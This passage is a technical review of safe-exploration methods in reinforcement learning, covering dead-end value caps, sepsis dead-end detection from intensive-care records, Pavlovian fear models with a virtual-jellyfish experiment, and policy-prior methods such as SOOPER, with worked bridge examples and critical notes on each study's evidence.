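where P_D is the probability that the action leads to a dead end and F_D the probability that it ends the trip badly at once. M_D is the probability that neither happens but the trip still ends badly, even though the agent acts as carefully as possible.

Since M_D cannot be negative, P_D + F_D is at most −Q_D. If an action leads to a dead end or an immediate failure with probability λ or more, the cap is at most 1 − λ. The agent therefore chooses an action at most 20% of the time if it has an 80% chance of such an outcome, and never if the outcome is certain. This limit holds for every λ at once, and nobody has to tell the agent which states are dead ends.

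The guarantee still holds with some errors in Q_D if the agent has learned the value of −1 for all dead ends, no other value is higher than its update target, and no value is positive. If the values of dead ends have only reached −0.9, the limit for λ = 0.8 rises from 20% to 28%, because 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Deep Q-learning tends to overestimate values, which makes Q_D too close to 0 and leads to more missed dangers but fewer false alarms.

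### Weak against moderate risks

At the fork, Q_D is −0.10 for the bridge and 0 for the detour. The agent may therefore cross the bridge on at most 90% of trips, and if it crosses that often, it falls on 9% of all trips. An untrained softmax agent crosses on half its trips, which is already below the cap, so the cap does not protect it.

If an action leads to failure with probability p, an agent that chooses it as often as the cap allows fails through that action with probability p(1 − p).

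| Chance of failure after the action | Highest permitted probability of the action | Resulting chance of failure per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

An agent that crosses as often as the cap allows is thus as likely to fall from a bridge that breaks on 10% of crossings as from one that breaks on 90%. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.05 would block both. The cap is useful mainly when an action almost always leads to disaster.

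Sometimes no policy can satisfy the cap. If a state has two actions and each leads to a dead end 60% of the time, the probability of choosing each action is capped at 40%, but the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

### Exploring a narrow bridge

Fatemi and colleagues designed the cap for environments with many dead ends and distant rewards, a combination they call the bridge effect. Suppose a bridge is ten steps long, and at each step the agent can go forward, left or right, but left and right lead over the edge. An agent that moves at random gets across once in 59,049 (3¹⁰) attempts on average.

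A secure random walk instead chooses each action with probability

η(a | s) = (1 + Q_D(s, a)) / Σ (1 + Q_D(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. If every action has a value of −1, the agent picks one at random. With a learning rate of 1 and falls that end the trip at once, a single fall sets the value of a sideways move to −1, and the agent never repeats that move. It therefore gets across after at most 20 falls. If each fall began with a long slide, it would need more, because it would first have to learn the values of the states in the slide.

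Limiting actions that may lead to a dead end speeds up learning, because an agent in a dead end has nothing useful left to learn about its task. In *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application for the method, Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri (2020) also state that Q-learning still finds the best task values. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end.

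Fatemi and colleagues compared the secure random walk with standard exploration methods on two sets of tasks. One included Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for its distant rewards and many fatal moves. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri compared secured and conventional training on a small bridge game, and claim that secured exploration needs far fewer training steps in such environments.

The secure random walk gives little protection at the original fork, where it takes the bridge on 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of trips, the same share as with the soft gate in POS. It gives no protection before the agent's first failures, because all its values start at 0, which the patent application calls a "presumption of innocence".

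In Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's procedure, the cap also applies only to exploratory moves. On other moves, the agent takes the action with the highest reward value. If falls carry no penalty, that action at the fork is to cross the bridge. If the agent explores on 10% of trips, it crosses the bridge on about 95% of all trips.

### Dead ends in intensive care

In 2021, Fatemi and colleagues applied the same value function to hospital records, where an algorithm cannot explore. They studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looked for treatments to avoid rather than for the best one. A medical dead end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

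The records came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. They covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. Each four-hour step had 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments. Each treatment combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two others estimated values from that state.

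One network estimated Q_D, with death as the bad ending. The other estimated Q_R, the largest achievable chance of recovery, using a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. Since every stay in the model ends in either recovery or death, exact values would satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and the second network would be redundant. But two networks trained on limited data make different errors, so the second serves as a check.

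In a small test maze, thresholds of −0.7 for Q_D and 0.7 for Q_R separated most dead ends from other states. For the patients, Fatemi and colleagues chose much looser thresholds to balance missed deaths against false alarms. They raised a red flag when Q_D was −0.25 or lower and Q_R was 0.75 or lower. For a yellow flag, the thresholds were −0.15 and 0.85. They tested the flags on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived, whose records they had not used for training.

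| Red flag | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient flagged up to 48 hours before the end of the record | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Treatment flagged 24 hours before the end | More than 12% | 0.6% |
| Flag lasting more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Survivors greatly outnumber patients who died, so even low false-alarm rates matter. If the 48-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the system would flag about eight patients who died and five who survived. A flag lasting more than eight hours was more reliable, with about 92 deaths to 13 survivors. But 89.3% of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours.

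A state can get a red flag without being a dead end. At the threshold, the estimated chance of death is only 25%, and even this estimate may be too high because training included extra examples of final steps before death. Fatemi and colleagues also used the median value over the 25 treatments for each state, because the highest value might be an extreme error. A state can therefore get a red flag even if its best treatment looks promising.

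Patients can't leave a true dead end, so a red flag that correctly marks one should never clear. Yet 32.6% of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours at some point, and only 13.9% had one throughout their last eight hours, so in many cases the flag must have cleared before death. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as exact dead ends, or using them alone to decide whether to treat someone.

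### What the records cannot show

Fatemi and colleagues also compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, aligning their records at the first flag. The estimated values were similar in the two groups before the flag and diverged afterwards. They began to drop 4 to 8 hours before the flag, when doctors were sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given had lower estimated values than the five best-rated ones, and Fatemi and colleagues conclude that better treatments were available.

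The records can't establish this, because the study didn't change any patient's treatment. Doctors give higher doses to patients who are getting worse, sometimes because of signs that the 44 measurements don't include. A network can then learn to associate high doses with death even if the doses do no harm. Similarly, if a warehouse sent only robots with worn brakes over the bridge, its records would make the bridge look too dangerous for robots with good brakes.

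The value −Q_D is supposed to be the smallest chance of death over all possible treatments, but the records contain only the treatments doctors chose. If every patient in some condition got the same treatment and died, the network's estimates for the other 24 treatments are guesses. The condition might look like a dead end only because nobody tried the treatment that works.

The definition of death adds to the uncertainty. Fatemi and colleagues use the last record of a patient who was about to die, which can be the point where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Some predictions may therefore reflect decisions to end care as well as the course of the disease. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the method on another hospital's data or asked clinicians to judge its recommendations, and they leave the causal question to later work.

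### Using the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) makes the cap stricter by predicting the whole distribution of outcomes. Its method, DistDeD, replaces Q_D with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. This average is never higher than the average over all outcomes, so the original guarantee still holds.

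For an outcome that is either −1 or 0, with a chance of failure p, the new cap is 1 − p/α if p is below α, and 0 otherwise.

| Chance of failure | Original cap | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, the agent may not cross the bridge at all. This fixes the weakness against moderate risks, but a value of −1 no longer means that failure is certain.

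Killian and colleagues tested DistDeD on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, using hourly time steps. It raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method, but it also flagged survivors earlier by a similar amount. A looser threshold alone would also give earlier flags.

Comparing the methods over all thresholds, using the area under the curve (AUC), gives better evidence. The AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen patient who died as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

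| Method | Without conservative term | With conservative term |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, as in 2021 | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distribution of outcomes | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Most of the gain comes from the conservative term, which lowers value estimates for actions that are rare in the data, even without a distribution. In theory, adding the distribution shouldn't improve the ranking, because when a patient either dies or recovers, the probability of death determines the whole distribution. The worst-case average then ranks patients in the same order as that probability, apart from ties. The distribution's improvement therefore probably comes from more accurate learning. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments.

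### More room for exploration

Assuming that the agent will act carefully later can also make a gate less restrictive. In Recovery RL, the harm value depends partly on the task policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) argues that a poor task policy early in training therefore makes too many actions look dangerous. The paper compares the agent to a beginner who drives off narrow roads a few times and decides never to use them again. With an expert ready to take over, the beginner could keep practising.

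The DEA-RRL variant calculates the harm value for the recovery policy alone. If that policy keeps harm as low as possible, its harm value is never higher than the task policy's. Any action that passes a check on the task policy's harm value therefore also passes a check on the recovery policy's at the same threshold, so the agent has at least as much room to explore.

A second theorem states when the gate keeps the agent out of dead ends. It assumes exact harm values, no randomness, and failure within H steps of entering a dead end. An action that leads to a dead end then has a harm value of at least γ^H, while an action that leads to a safe state has a value of 0, so a threshold of γ^H separates the two. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35.

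The theorem doesn't cover the bridge, where falls are random. With the same discount, the bridge has a harm value of 0.081, so a threshold of 0.35 would let the agent cross on every trip. Zhang and colleagues used a small threshold in practice to allow for randomness and errors.

The harm value and recovery policy were trained on 2 million recorded steps, half from an ordinary learner's training and half from random actions, and then kept fixed. The harm value's updates used only recorded actions, but the recovery policy may still try an unrecorded one, which can be the only chance of avoiding harm if every recorded action is dangerous.

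They tested DEA-RRL on five navigation tasks in which any violation ended the episode.

| Task | Reward: Recovery RL | DEA-RRL | Training violations: Recovery RL | DEA-RRL | Final violation rate: Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
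| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 | 22.0% | 4.8% |

DEA-RRL earned far more reward than Recovery RL on three tasks and had fewer training violations on four. Its final policies were less safe on DynamicEnv and CarGoal1, so allowing more actions sometimes reduced safety. The violation counts exclude accidents in the recorded data. The change of assumed policy can't explain the whole improvement, because the two methods also learned differently from the recorded data and only Recovery RL kept updating its harm value during the task.

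Since DEA-RRL's gate doesn't depend on the task policy, Zhang and colleagues could add it to already trained agents. On PointGoal1, an agent trained without protection violated the constraints in 75% of test episodes. With the gate, it had no violations in 500 episodes, and its reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6. On DoggoGoal1, adding the gate after training gave a reward of 13.3, almost twice DEA-RRL's reward when trained with the gate, but the unprotected agent committed 31,450 violations during training.

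## Relaxing caution as uncertainty falls

A fixed threshold or harm weight makes an agent as cautious on its thousandth trip as on its first. An agent would do better to start out cautious and relax as it learns where the danger is. Mahajan and colleagues tried this in simulation and then looked for the same pattern in people. Their model, Pavlovian avoidance learning (PAL), adds a learned fear of places to an ordinary reinforcement learner and gives that fear less weight as outcomes become more predictable.

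### A fear value attached to places

PAL combines two learners. The instrumental one is ordinary Q-learning, and its value Q(s, a) adds rewards and punishments together. The Pavlovian one learns only from punishments. It turns each reward R into a pain signal

p = −min(R, 0)

and learns how much pain to expect from each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α (p + γ V_p(s′) − V_p(s))

V_p is a harm value for states, so it can't show which of two actions is the dangerous one. MaxPain attaches pain to actions, but PAL needs a list of the actions in each state that count as withdrawal, and adds fear only to those:

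preference(a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω V_p(s) for a withdrawal action

preference(a) = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) for any other action

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the agent picks an action by softmax.

At the fork, with a fall penalty of 20, Q is 6 for the bridge and 5 for the detour. Suppose that the detour counts as withdrawal and that only falls count as pain. An agent that takes each route half the time expects 0.5 × 0.10 × 20 = 1 point of pain, so V_p is 1. At a temperature of 1, the weight then has this effect:

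| Weight ω | Preference for bridge | Preference for detour | Chance of taking the bridge | Fall penalty with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 73% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 40 |

The last column gives the penalty at which an agent with a single value would cross equally often. For one choice with V_p fixed at 1, that penalty is 20 + 20ω, so a heavier penalty could have the same effect here as a constant fear weight.

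V_p also changes with the agent's behaviour. An agent that crosses the bridge less often experiences less pain, so its fear at the fork drops and it crosses a little more. With ω held at 1, it ends up crossing on 34% of trips instead of 27%.

In a weighted sum, enough reward can still outweigh fear whenever ω is below 1. For example, if the penalty per step is 1 point instead of 0.5, an agent with ω = 0.5 and V_p = 1 crosses on 88% of trips.

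### How surprise sets the weight

In the flexible version of PAL, ω follows the size of recent prediction errors. At each state the agent updates a running average Ω of the absolute error |δ| in its Q-values, and scales it:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α) Ω + α_Ω α |δ|

ω = min(κ Ω, 1)

Here α is the ordinary learning rate, α_Ω sets how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into the weight ω. Psychologists call this kind of average Pearce-Hall associability. Errors tend to shrink as the agent's values become more accurate, so ω should fall as the agent learns.

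Mahajan and colleagues used α = 0.1, α_Ω = 0.6 and κ = 6.5 in their main simulation, so each new error has a weight of 0.06 in the average. Starting from zero, three errors of size 1 raise ω to 0.39, then 0.76, then 1. If the errors stop, the average falls by 6% per step and halves in about 11 steps.

These settings suit a task in which the goal is worth 1 point. On the bridge, the first safe crossing brings 9.5 points at the last step, where the agent expected 0. That single error would push ω to 1, although nothing bad happened. Even once the values are exact, the last step produces an average absolute error of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4 points, so an agent that kept crossing would never relax its caution. A designer would have to choose a much smaller κ for this task, and would need to know roughly how large the errors will be to choose it well.

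### A lethal first mistake

In the grid-world simulations, Q, V_p and Ω all start at zero, so PAL becomes cautious only after its first surprises. On its first trip, the agent has a 50% chance of taking the bridge and a 5% overall chance of falling, the same as an agent without fear. If a fall on that trip destroys the robot, the fear system never affects its behavior.

Safe crossings give the agent some protection before its first fall by making its choices more random, although it has not learned that the bridge is dangerous. They raise ω, but V_p is still zero, so a higher weight only shrinks the differences between the Q-values. Suppose that an agent that has not yet fallen has estimates of 9 for the bridge and 5 for the detour. It crosses the bridge on 98% of trips with ω = 0, on 88% with ω = 0.5 and on 50% with ω = 1.

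Even a fall that the robot survives doesn't protect it right away. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fall worth 20 points of pain raises V_p on the bridge to 2. V_p at the fork stays at zero until the robot steps onto the bridge again, and then rises only to 0.2. The fall also updates the Q-values, but this would happen in a robot without a fear system too.

In one of Mahajan and colleagues' additional simulations, a predator moves along a fixed path. An agent that collides with it dies, which ends the episode and loses the agent 1 point. The agent starts the next episode with everything it has learned, including its fear of the predator. The simulation can show that an agent dies less often over many lives, but an animal or a robot that dies has no later episodes.

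A reviewer for *eLife*, the journal that published the paper, made a similar point, calling the model "useful for avoiding cumulatively excessive pain but not instantaneous destruction". In their first reply, Mahajan and colleagues answered that separate fear does protect against large rewards that lead to death, "up to a point", because a recent run of successful avoidance does not overwrite that fear. This holds for states the agent stays out of, but at the fork, where the agent makes the decision, V_p goes down each time it takes a painless route.

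Starting the agent with some fear reduces the early risk, but that fear fades even when the agent learns nothing about the bridge. If V_p at the fork starts at 3 and ω at 1, the agent crosses on about 5% of first trips and falls on about 0.5%. Each trip over the detour lowers V_p at the fork by 10%, assuming the detour starts without fear. After ten such trips, V_p is 1.05 and the chance of crossing has risen to 26%, even with ω still at 1.

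Mahajan and colleagues set the starting value of Ω to zero because they saw no principled way to choose another. They left it to later work to study inborn fear values, like the negative starting values in Mahajan and Seymour's simulation of mice.

### Fixed and flexible fear in grid worlds

The main simulation used a grid world with the start in one corner, a goal worth 1 point in the opposite corner, and some painful cells that each subtracted 0.1 points. One move in ten went sideways. Mahajan and colleagues compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with the flexible weight and with plain Q-learning, over 1,000 episodes and ten runs.

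As the fixed weight rose to 0.5, the agents suffered less pain but needed more steps to reach the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it lost track of the goal, and an episode ended only when the agent reached it. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

The flexible weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero, which with κ = 6.5 corresponds to an average error of about 0.065 points. Because 0.42 is close to 0.5, the safest of the fixed weights, the most informative comparison would be with an agent whose weight stays at 0.42 throughout. If that agent did as well, the benefit would come from a better average weight and not from changing it over time. Mahajan and colleagues report only the three fixed values in this grid world.

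Another test favours the flexible weight more clearly. Halfway through the 1,000 episodes, the researchers moved the goal to a different corner. The flexible agent found it efficiently, while the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept to its old behaviour, and less of the new goal's value spread back to earlier states. Moving the goal also makes predictions wrong again, so a flexible weight should rise for a while before it falls.

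They also ran experiments in three other environments: the predator, a maze with painful walls taken from the MaxPain work, and a task with three routes. The best fixed weight was different in each. The flexible weight gave a good balance of pain and steps in all three, after they searched separately in each environment for the κ and α_Ω that did best on the paper's own trade-off score. The results held for settings close to the chosen ones.

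Mahajan and colleagues claim that suitable settings exist, and they call this claim "a modest one". They don't claim that an agent could find those settings before it has made its mistakes. The search needs many complete learning runs, each including the pain that the method is supposed to reduce. In a simulator, this uses only computing time. For a robot that has to learn on its own hardware, choosing a fixed weight by trial has the same problem, but the flexible version has two settings to choose instead of one.

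### When fear hides the reward

Constant fear also changes what the agent learns. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, but reaching the larger reward meant crossing painful cells that subtracted at least 0.5 points. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and plain Q-learning reached the two goals about equally often. As the fixed fear weight rose, the agent went left more often, and the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the right arm.

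The agent had learned less about the right arm because it went there less. A hard gate that blocks the bridge before the agent has any data on it causes the same problem, except that fear makes the visits rarer instead of stopping them. Mahajan and colleagues present the result as an advantage because the agent softly limits its losses by giving up routes that bring harm now and reward later. But giving up 0.9 points to avoid a bruise is worthwhile if the damage builds up, not if the bruise heals.

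In the three-route task, the routes had different amounts of pain, and the longest had none. Raising the fixed weight up to 0.7 reduced pain. Above 0.7, both pain and steps increased because the agent tried to stay in painless cells while it searched for the goal. The search took so long that random sideways moves carried it into painful cells anyway, and the goal's value had spread too weakly to guide it out.

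Part of the failure at high weights may come from the factor (1 − ω), which shrinks every Q-value. At ω = 0.9, this affects the choice between two non-withdrawal actions in the same way as raising the temperature tenfold. In the grid worlds, the temperature falls from 1 to about 0.04 by the last episode. With a goal worth 1 point and a discount of 0.99, a step towards the goal is worth about 0.02 points more than a step away from it. At that final temperature, the odds of choosing the step towards the goal over the step away are roughly 1.7 to 1 for a plain Q-learning agent, but only 1.05 to 1 for an agent with ω = 0.9. The second agent would therefore wander even without any fear. Earlier models of Pavlovian bias in people added the bias without shrinking the Q-values, and a simulation built that way could separate the effect of the bias from that of the shrinking.

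Fear can also lead an agent to choose the wrong action. Mahajan and colleagues based another simulation on a theory of chronic pain. The agent started in a place that kept hurting and had an extra action, staying still. Moving to the goal would have ended the pain, but an agent with constant fear often stayed put until the episode ended after 100 steps, so it was neither safe nor efficient. The flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal, but it needed very different settings from those in the earlier simulation, although both were small grid worlds. α_Ω was 0.01 instead of 0.6, and the running average of surprise took almost 700 steps to halve instead of 11.

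### Shocks from virtual jellyfish

Mahajan and colleagues tested whether people relax their fear in the same way by having volunteers respond to jellyfish of four colours in virtual reality. On each trial, the participant either touched the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and might then get an electric shock. The shock was set at 80% of the strongest level the participant had said they could tolerate for the whole session. The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed data from 28, because one withdrew and another turned out to have a chronic pain condition.

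Each person did 240 trials, 60 per colour. Touching was the right response to one colour throughout, and pulling back was the right response to another. The right response led to a shock 20% of the time and the wrong one 80% of the time. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the person did. After that, they followed the same rules as the first two. If fear works as in PAL, people should pull back from jellyfish they ought to touch and pull back faster than they touch, and both tendencies should weaken as outcomes become more predictable.

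Participants received 88.96 shocks on average. Random responses would have led to 120 and perfect responses to 66, so participants learned to avoid many shocks but still received many that they could have avoided.

Direct measures of behaviour did not confirm the predictions. In the first half, the bias towards pulling back narrowly missed significance in choices (p = 0.0504) and was not significant in reaction times (p = 0.088). Evidence for the most important claim, that the bias shrinks as uncertainty falls, was weaker still (p = 0.76 for choices and p = 0.15 for reaction times). Mahajan and colleagues argue that these measures are too noisy, because they don't separate fearful withdrawals from random tries or account for people's general tendency to touch the jellyfish. Skin conductance might have provided independent evidence of fear, but movement spoiled those recordings, along with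 the brain and muscle signals.

The support for flexible fear comes from comparing models. The researchers fitted four models to the choices and four more to the choices and reaction times together, then scored how well each predicted data it was not fitted to. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general bias to touch or pull back | 7,960 | 12,303 |
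| With fixed fear as well | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The general bias, which is unrelated to learned fear, improved the score most. Adding a fixed fear weight improved the score by only 12 points for choices and 7 for the combined data. Letting that weight vary improved it by a further 84 and 91 points, respectively, and the fitted weight declined over the trials, as the theory predicts.

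The score is minus twice the log of the probability the model gave to each choice a person made, summed over all trials. If it covers all 28 × 240 = 6,720 choices, an 84-point improvement means that the typical probability rose from 55.4% to 55.7%. A gain this small can still be real when it adds up over thousands of trials.

The design also leaves other explanations open because uncertainty always fell between the first half and the second. If fear faded for another reason, such as people getting used to the shocks, it could look as if it followed uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would make some jellyfish less predictable in the second half. They also overstate the fall in uncertainty when they write that the second half had none. A correct response still led to a shock one time in five. For a person who knew the odds and always responded correctly, the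 average absolute error would drop only from 0.41 to 0.32.

In a separate virtual maze with three routes, 16 people walked to a visible goal 20 times, with a 75% chance of a shock in painful areas. Mahajan and colleagues plotted each person's shocks against their steps to examine the trade-off between them, but did not use this maze to compare fixed and flexible fear.

The journal's editors rated the work important and its evidence convincing. The model comparison supports a fear weight that changes during the task, but factors other than uncertainty could have caused the change. Mahajan is more cautious in his thesis, where he presents the idea as a hypothesis and the experiment as "a basic test" of it.

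### Would a heavier penalty do the same?

The same reviewer who doubted PAL's protection against sudden destruction also questioned whether it needs a separate fear system. Mahajan and colleagues did not compare PAL in their simulations with plain Q-learning that gives punishments more weight, and the reviewer expected such an agent to do just as well. They conceded that it might, and withdrew any claim that the separate system is necessary. They suggest that fear may be how the brain gives punishments more weight, since researchers using brain imaging have located fear circuits but no clear counterpart for a scaled punishment, though this gives a robot designer no reason to prefer either version.

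The reviewer's objection looks right for a fixed weight, at least at the fork, where each weight corresponds to a penalty. A changing weight is harder to reproduce with a single value. The designer could let the penalty rise and fall with the agent's surprise, but the Q-values would have to adjust to the new penalty after every change, which takes many crossings at a learning rate of 0.1. An agent that stores harm values separately can change their weight on the next step. This is a good argument for separate values, and a simulation with a surprise-dependent penalty could test it.

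Another reviewer asked whether an objective such as conditional value at risk could produce the same caution. Mahajan and colleagues agree that it could lead to similar choices. In their view, though, risk-averse objectives correctly solve the wrong problem, because the agent ends up optimising its worst outcomes, while Pavlovian fear addresses the right problem with a wrong solution. They also doubt that a risk-averse objective would explain why people pull back faster than they reach out.

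To find the withdrawal actions in the grid worlds, Mahajan and colleagues first trained an agent in the same environment with punishments only, starting it from random positions. A reviewer also objected that this agent would have to run into a great deal of danger to learn how to avoid it. They replied by comparing pre-training to evolution, which has given animals ready-made defensive movements. The comparison helps explain animals, but for a machine pre-training is a separate learning phase. The reported pain totals appear to leave out this phase, since they cover only the 1,000 episodes that follow.

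But pre-training may not be essential. Mahajan and colleagues also tried a version that learned separate punishment values for actions during the task itself, and its total pain and number of steps were similar. They consider this version redundant and unlikely as a theory of the brain. Engineers would probably still prefer it, because nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as withdrawal.

### Uncertainty that learning cannot remove

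An agent can be uncertain because it has seen too little, or because the world is random. More data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty, but both kinds cause prediction errors. In the main grid world, ω settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because one move in ten still sent the agent sideways after it had learned all it could.

This lasting caution might be welcome on the bridge, since the remaining errors come from falls. But the running average would be nearly as high if the errors came from harmless variation in reward. If the bridge never failed and the goal gave either 5 or 15 points with equal probability, the average error at the last step would still be 5 points with exact values, compared with 5.4 for the bridge that drops one robot in ten. An agent with any fear left from elsewhere would then stay cautious unnecessarily. This could not happen in the jellyfish experiment, because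 there were no rewards and every error concerned a shock.

The average can also fall when the agent has learned nothing about the danger. The detour has no surprises once the agent knows it. If one running average covers the whole task, each ten-step trip over the detour cuts it by 46%, and five trips cut it by 95%. If an agent switched to the detour after a fall, its caution would soon drop enough for it to try the bridge again, with no new evidence about the bridge.

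Harm that is certain also produces no errors once the agent expects it. When ω falls, the agent relies on its Q-values alone. With exact Q-values and a fall penalty of 20, it goes back to taking the bridge on 73% of trips. Relaxing fear is therefore safe only if the penalty in the Q-values is already right. The fear system can compensate for Q-values that are still wrong, but not for a fall penalty that the designer set too low.

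Mahajan and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish kinds of uncertainty and call it crude but easy to compute. They also mention evidence that people may care about being able to control an outcome rather than predict it. Control and predictability changed together in the jellyfish task.

### Letting errors, schedules or data relax the limit

Mahajan and colleagues borrowed the grid layout for their main simulation from Gehring and Precup, whose agent keeps a separate error estimate for each action. Safe trips over the detour therefore don't make the agent less cautious about the bridge. If someone repairs the bridge, the errors for crossing it shrink with each trip, and the agent becomes less cautious. The method doesn't need a list of withdrawal actions or a separate harm value, but it would also make the agent avoid the harmless lottery.

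A designer can avoid measuring uncertainty by relaxing the limit on a schedule. Mahajan and colleagues lower the temperature after every episode, whatever the agent has learned. SafeExplorer similarly widens a safety limit on a robot's height and tilt during training. At the fork, a schedule might allow 0.01 expected falls per trip for the first 100 trips and 0.05 after that. If the agent keeps to these limits, the designer knows in advance that it will fall at most 1 + 45 = 46 times on average in the first 1,000 trips.

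But a schedule raises the budget over time even if the agent has learned little. An agent that can't rule out that every crossing ends in a fall can cross only about once in 100 trips under the first budget. The budget then becomes five times larger after a single crossing. A slower schedule would be safer, but it would also hold back an agent that had learned quickly from a simulator or from similar bridges. The designer could instead tie each increase to evidence, for example by waiting for 59 crossings without a fall, which would bring the 95% upper bound on the risk of a fall per crossing below 0.05.

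Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, relax caution as data accumulate and begin with the most cautious behaviour. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs a prior policy that is safe but may earn little reward. A designer might train one on recorded data or in a simulator. The agent explores with a second policy, and before each step it adds up the harm so far and a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come:

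harm so far + γ^t Q_c(s, a) < d

Here d is the budget for the episode, t is the number of steps taken, and Q_c(s, a) estimates the harm if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior policy. If the sum stays below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy acts.

The pessimism comes from a learned model of how actions change the state. At every predicted step, SOOPER adds a penalty to the expected cost in proportion to the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 5 points of harm, the agent has already caused 2, and the model predicts 2.5 more, without discounting. If the uncertainty penalty adds 1 point, the total is 5.5 and the prior policy takes over. Once more data have cut the penalty to 0.4, the total is 4.9 and the agent may go ahead. The model separates random noise from uncertainty due to limited data, so persistent noise doesn't keep this penalty high, whereas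 it does keep ω high in PAL.

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends when the prior policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely earn more itself, and it loses little by handing over when it can't. This setup also turns a problem with a harm limit into one without a limit, which standard algorithms can solve.

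Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies its limit on expected harm in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, whereas ActSafe guarantees only a good final policy and may earn little while it explores. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more than earlier methods on standard benchmarks, and also worked on real hardware.

The proof assumes that the prior policy is safe in the real environment, that harm and movements change smoothly from one state to the next, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. A bridge that looks sound and then breaks violates the smoothness assumption. Like ActSafe, SOOPER can also get stuck at the fork and never cross a repaired bridge if data from the detour contain no information about the bridge. PAL makes the opposite error, since it crosses on half of its first trips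 and learns caution afterwards.

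## Measuring harm, learning speed and the failures of a gate

SOOPER scores better than PAL on a count of falls, even if someone has repaired the bridge and SOOPER never detects the repair. To judge whether caution was worthwhile, a designer has to measure both how much harm it prevented and how much it reduced learning and reward.

### What to record

Total harm over training includes every fall from the first trip onwards. It should also include falls during pre-training and data collection, which several of the studies above leave out. Harm at the end is the fall rate of the finished policy, with learning switched off. The two can differ greatly. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), two comparison methods, CPO and LAMBDA, took about 1.5 million steps to meet the harm limit, while the new method, CERL, stayed within it throughout.

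Learning speed is measured by the number of steps an agent needs to reach a set level of performance, such as 6 points per trip at the fork. Runs that never reach the target have to stay in the comparison as failures, because dropping them can make a method look faster than it is.

The designer of a gate also needs to measure the share of actions it blocks, its false alarms and its missed dangers. A false alarm is a blocked action whose true risk was below the limit, and a missed danger is an allowed action whose true risk was above it. A single outcome doesn't reveal either. With a limit of 0.05, the gate is right to block the bridge even though nine in ten crossings would have gone well. If another bridge fails on 4% of crossings, a fall from it isn't a missed danger, because the risk was below the limit. The designer therefore has to group actions with similar harm values and check how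 often they end in harm. For actions with an undiscounted harm value near 0.10, that should be about 10% of the time.

False alarms are harder to count than missed dangers because a blocked action has no outcome. A simulator can carry out the blocked action in a copy of the situation. On a real machine, the gate can record which actions it would block, without blocking them, while a person supervises.

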